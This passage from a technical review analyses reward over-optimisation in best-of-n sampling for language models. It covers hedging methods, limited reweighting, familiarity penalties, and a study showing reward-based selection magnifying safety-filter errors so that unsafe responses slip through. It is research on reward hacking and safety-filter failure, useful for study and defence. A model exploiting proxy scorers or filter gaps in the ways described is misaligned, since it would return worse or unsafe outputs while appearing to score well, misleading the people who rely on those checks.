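Khalaf and colleagues analysed why the curve has a peak. Let r(u) be the average true reward, or quality, of responses at rank u in the scorer's ordering. The average for best-of-n is then

f(n) = ∫ r(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to u = 1

As n grows, best-of-n selects more often from the responses the scorer ranks highest. Suppose ranks run from 0 to 1 and the scorer orders the lower 95% of responses perfectly, with quality equal to rank, but the top 5% have a quality of 0. A single draw has an average quality of 0.45. Best-of-4 raises the average to its peak of 0.62 because it usually avoids both the low ranks and the worthless top. The average then falls to 0.52 for n = 10 and 0.07 for n = 50.

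They prove that f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. True reward can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Only the third pattern is over-optimisation, although the researchers call the result "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It occurs when the highest-scoring responses are worse than those ranked somewhat lower.

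The theorem assumes that true reward is bounded and never negative, and that more selection consistently shifts probability towards higher scores, as it does in best-of-n. These assumptions don't quite guarantee its conclusion. Suppose r(u) is 1 for ranks between 0.6 and 0.8 and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all other ranks. The average true reward is then 0.20 for n = 1, 0.30 for n = 3, 0.03 for n = 20 and 0.63 for n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if r(u) itself rises and then falls, as in the example with the worthless top 5%. Without that condition, a search for the best n could stop at an early peak and miss a higher one.

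### Soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues propose "hedging", which means relying less on the highest scores. They compare best-of-n with two other methods. One of them, soft best-of-n, draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, the scores have no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. For the four answers in the first table, soft best-of-n with λ = 0.5 selects C 53% of the time and B 32%. The expected quality is 5.7, compared with 5 for best-of-4.

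Best-of-Poisson returns the highest-scoring output from a pool of random size. The size is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so the pool is never empty. This closely approximates the formula behind preference tuning, which multiplies the generator's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ in KL divergence by at most 0.007 nats at the same average score. Best-of-Poisson has one setting, whereas soft best-of-n has two. True reward can still fall if μ is too large, so the method does not prevent over-optimisation by itself.

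HedgeTune finds the setting at which true reward peaks. It needs responses with both proxy scores and true ratings, and the ratings could come from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to ranks and searches for the point where the slope of f is zero. For soft best-of-n, true reward and rank are uncorrelated among the selected responses at this point, so favouring higher ranks more strongly would not improve true reward.

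The researchers built the problem into their first experiment. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt from the TL;DR collection of Reddit posts and scored them with a reward model. They defined true reward as equal to that score except among the highest-scoring responses, where true reward fell as the score rose. When this reversal affected the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once the pool reached around 50 responses.

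Their second experiment used proxies with 44 million parameters, each trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons reflecting a gold model's preferences. In some cases, a quarter of the labels were wrong. The researchers tested each proxy on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses per prompt. When true reward rose and then fell, all three methods avoided the decline with the right setting. Some proxies' scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, and in those cases it was best to ignore the proxy score.

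These results don't show that soft selection beats a well-chosen n. In the example with the worthless top 5%, soft selection by rank from a very large pool reaches at most 0.59, slightly less than the 0.62 from best-of-4. Soft selection does, however, reduce the harm from using a pool that is far too large.

Soft selection has had mixed results elsewhere. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, using separate scores for safety and task success. With 75 candidates per decision, no single temperature was best for both goals under every type of scoring error.

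### Staying near the generator

A scorer that is accurate on average can still fail when used for best-of-n selection, because selection can make a rare output up to n times as probable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the resulting loss can grow in proportion to √n × ε, where ε is the scorer's typical error on ordinary outputs. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this term is 0.04 when n = 16 and reaches 1, the whole scale, when n = 10,000.

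Their alternative limits how much more probable any output can become. It multiplies the generator's probability for each output by

max(0, (score − c)/β)

The constant c makes the new probabilities add up to one, and β sets the strength of the limit. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no output can become more than 11 times as probable as before, however large the pool. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 draws then appears in at most about one output in 900. Exponential weighting with the same β could make an output up to 22,000 times as probable.

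Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with pools of 8,192 responses from the small model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with an ordinary response:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | With limited reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
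| Armo, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The limit prevented a loss with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two strongest. The researchers reported the best β for each case, which favours their method. In theory, the ideal β depends on the scorer's error and on how often the generator produces good responses, and a developer may know neither.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

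Limiting every output equally also holds back good responses that the generator rarely writes. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the score of each response according to how unfamiliar it is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network predicts well for text like its training examples and badly for other text, so its prediction error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

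cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

Training requires typical responses but no ratings. The name comes from "curiosity", a reinforcement learning method in which the same kind of prediction error serves as a reward for exploring new situations.

Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 responses per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST. They trained the small network on GSM8K only, then also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy for any n, followed by the accuracy for n = 512:

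| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy for n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points and nearly eliminated the decline. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares peak accuracy with caution to final accuracy without it. Comparing the two peaks gives a relative gain of 4.2%, or 3.3 percentage points.

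Selecting by familiarity alone did almost as well on GSM8K as combining it with the reward model, and did better on the other two tests. The reward model therefore added little on GSM8K and made results worse on the others, so the experiment mostly shows how to limit the damage from a weak reward model. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger one would need less correction.

Formatting may explain some of the improvement. On one problem, the penalty moved a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format from first place to 996th out of 1,000. On another, it moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first.

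Versions of the small network that predicted the reward model's features more accurately led to lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar text well. Predicting the output of a random network, as some curiosity methods do, worked much worse than predicting the reward model's features.

### Selection behind a safety filter

Many systems sample n responses, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the remaining one with the highest reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, showed that selecting for reward can magnify the filter's mistakes. If 1% of responses are unsafe but pass the filter, and the reward model scores them above all the safe ones, the chance of returning an unsafe response is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 500.

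Best-of-n selection can pick mostly unsafe responses even if the reward model does not prefer them on average. In a simulation, 39% of responses were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The safe responses had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe ones. As n rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%.

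The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues used a Qwen model to generate 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and judged safety with a separate classifier. As n rose from 1 to 256, selection with the reward model Beaver increased the share of unsafe responses from 9.1% to 13.4%. With Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%.

The responses and the filter were the same for both reward models, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. For n = 256, no safe response passed the filter in 1.6% of cases. An unsafe response outscored the safe ones in a further 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

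The researchers also tried the limited reweighting from Huang and colleagues on the responses that passed the filter. With Beaver, it kept the share of unsafe selections closer to the starting rate. With Skywork, it returned more unsafe responses than ordinary best-of-n (8.7% against 6.8%) because it also limited the benefit of a good ranking. The reweighting cannot identify the unsafe responses that the filter has let through.

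### What each remedy needs and gives up

| Remedy | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller n | True ratings of some outputs, to find the peak | Good outputs that the generator rarely writes |
| Soft best-of-n | True ratings, to set λ | The best output in some cases where the scorer is right |
| Limited reweighting | A limit suited to the scorer's error | Large increases in the probability of rare good outputs |
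| Caution | Ordinary responses without ratings, and a penalty strength | Good outputs in an unfamiliar style |

A natural first step against over-optimisation is to use a smaller n, which also saves computation. But the n at which performance peaks may differ between prompts, so a single value may not suit them all. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes a rule for stopping the search early, based on the behaviour of extreme scores. Where over-optimisation occurred, the rule gave better results than ordinary best-of-n with much less computation.

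Caution appears to need no true ratings, but a developer still has to choose λ. A rough choice may be enough, since the two best of the six settings gave similar results on GSM8K. Checking that any of these remedies works still requires an independent measure of quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a test for dangerous score tails and likewise presents it as an audit that needs independent verification.

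### From reward models to discriminators

The argument about selection and error applies to any scorer, including a classifier that estimates whether a human wrote a text. The KL formula also applies, because it depends only on how the scorer ranks outputs. Squashing the discriminator's score into a probability between 0 and 1 does not change the ranking, so it gives no protection against over-optimisation in best-of-n.

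Even when the discriminator makes no errors, best-of-n can also overuse features that are more common in human text than in the generator's. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of human texts and 1% of the generator's. An ideal discriminator scores texts with the phrase higher, because humans write them ten times as often as the generator does. Best-of-100 then returns a text with the phrase 63% of the time. Soft best-of-n with λ = 1, applied to the discriminator's log-odds, is the resampling method of Deng and colleagues. With a large pool, it returns a text with the phrase about 10% of the time, which matches the human rate.

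Caution would need adapting because it penalises text unlike the generator's usual output, including the kinds of text that humans write but the generator seldom does, which a discriminator should favour. Training the small network on both human and machine texts might solve this. Caution would then penalise text that resembles neither, such as the random tokens and word-swapped passages that earlier discriminators misclassified.

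None of these reward-model studies tested a discriminator that distinguishes human from machine text, so the equivalent of Gao and colleagues' curve for such a discriminator is unknown. Its errors could also have heavier tails than those of reward models. Measuring the curve would require readers or a held-out discriminator to judge the outputs selected at many values of n.

The effect of steering during generation is even less certain. Gao and colleagues left beam search for future work, and Wachi and colleagues' theory covers neither beam search nor tree search. Repeated selection can exert far more pressure than a single choice between finished texts. Picking the best of four draws at each of 60 steps could add up to 60 × 0.64, or about 38 nats of KL divergence. A single choice would need about 10¹⁷ candidates to match that. The real figure would be much lower wherever the next token is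 nearly certain, because the four draws would usually be the same. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal divergence need not mean equal over-optimisation. The collapse of Discriminative Adversarial Search at α = 5 is consistent with excessive pressure, but nobody has measured the KL divergence at which its performance peaks.
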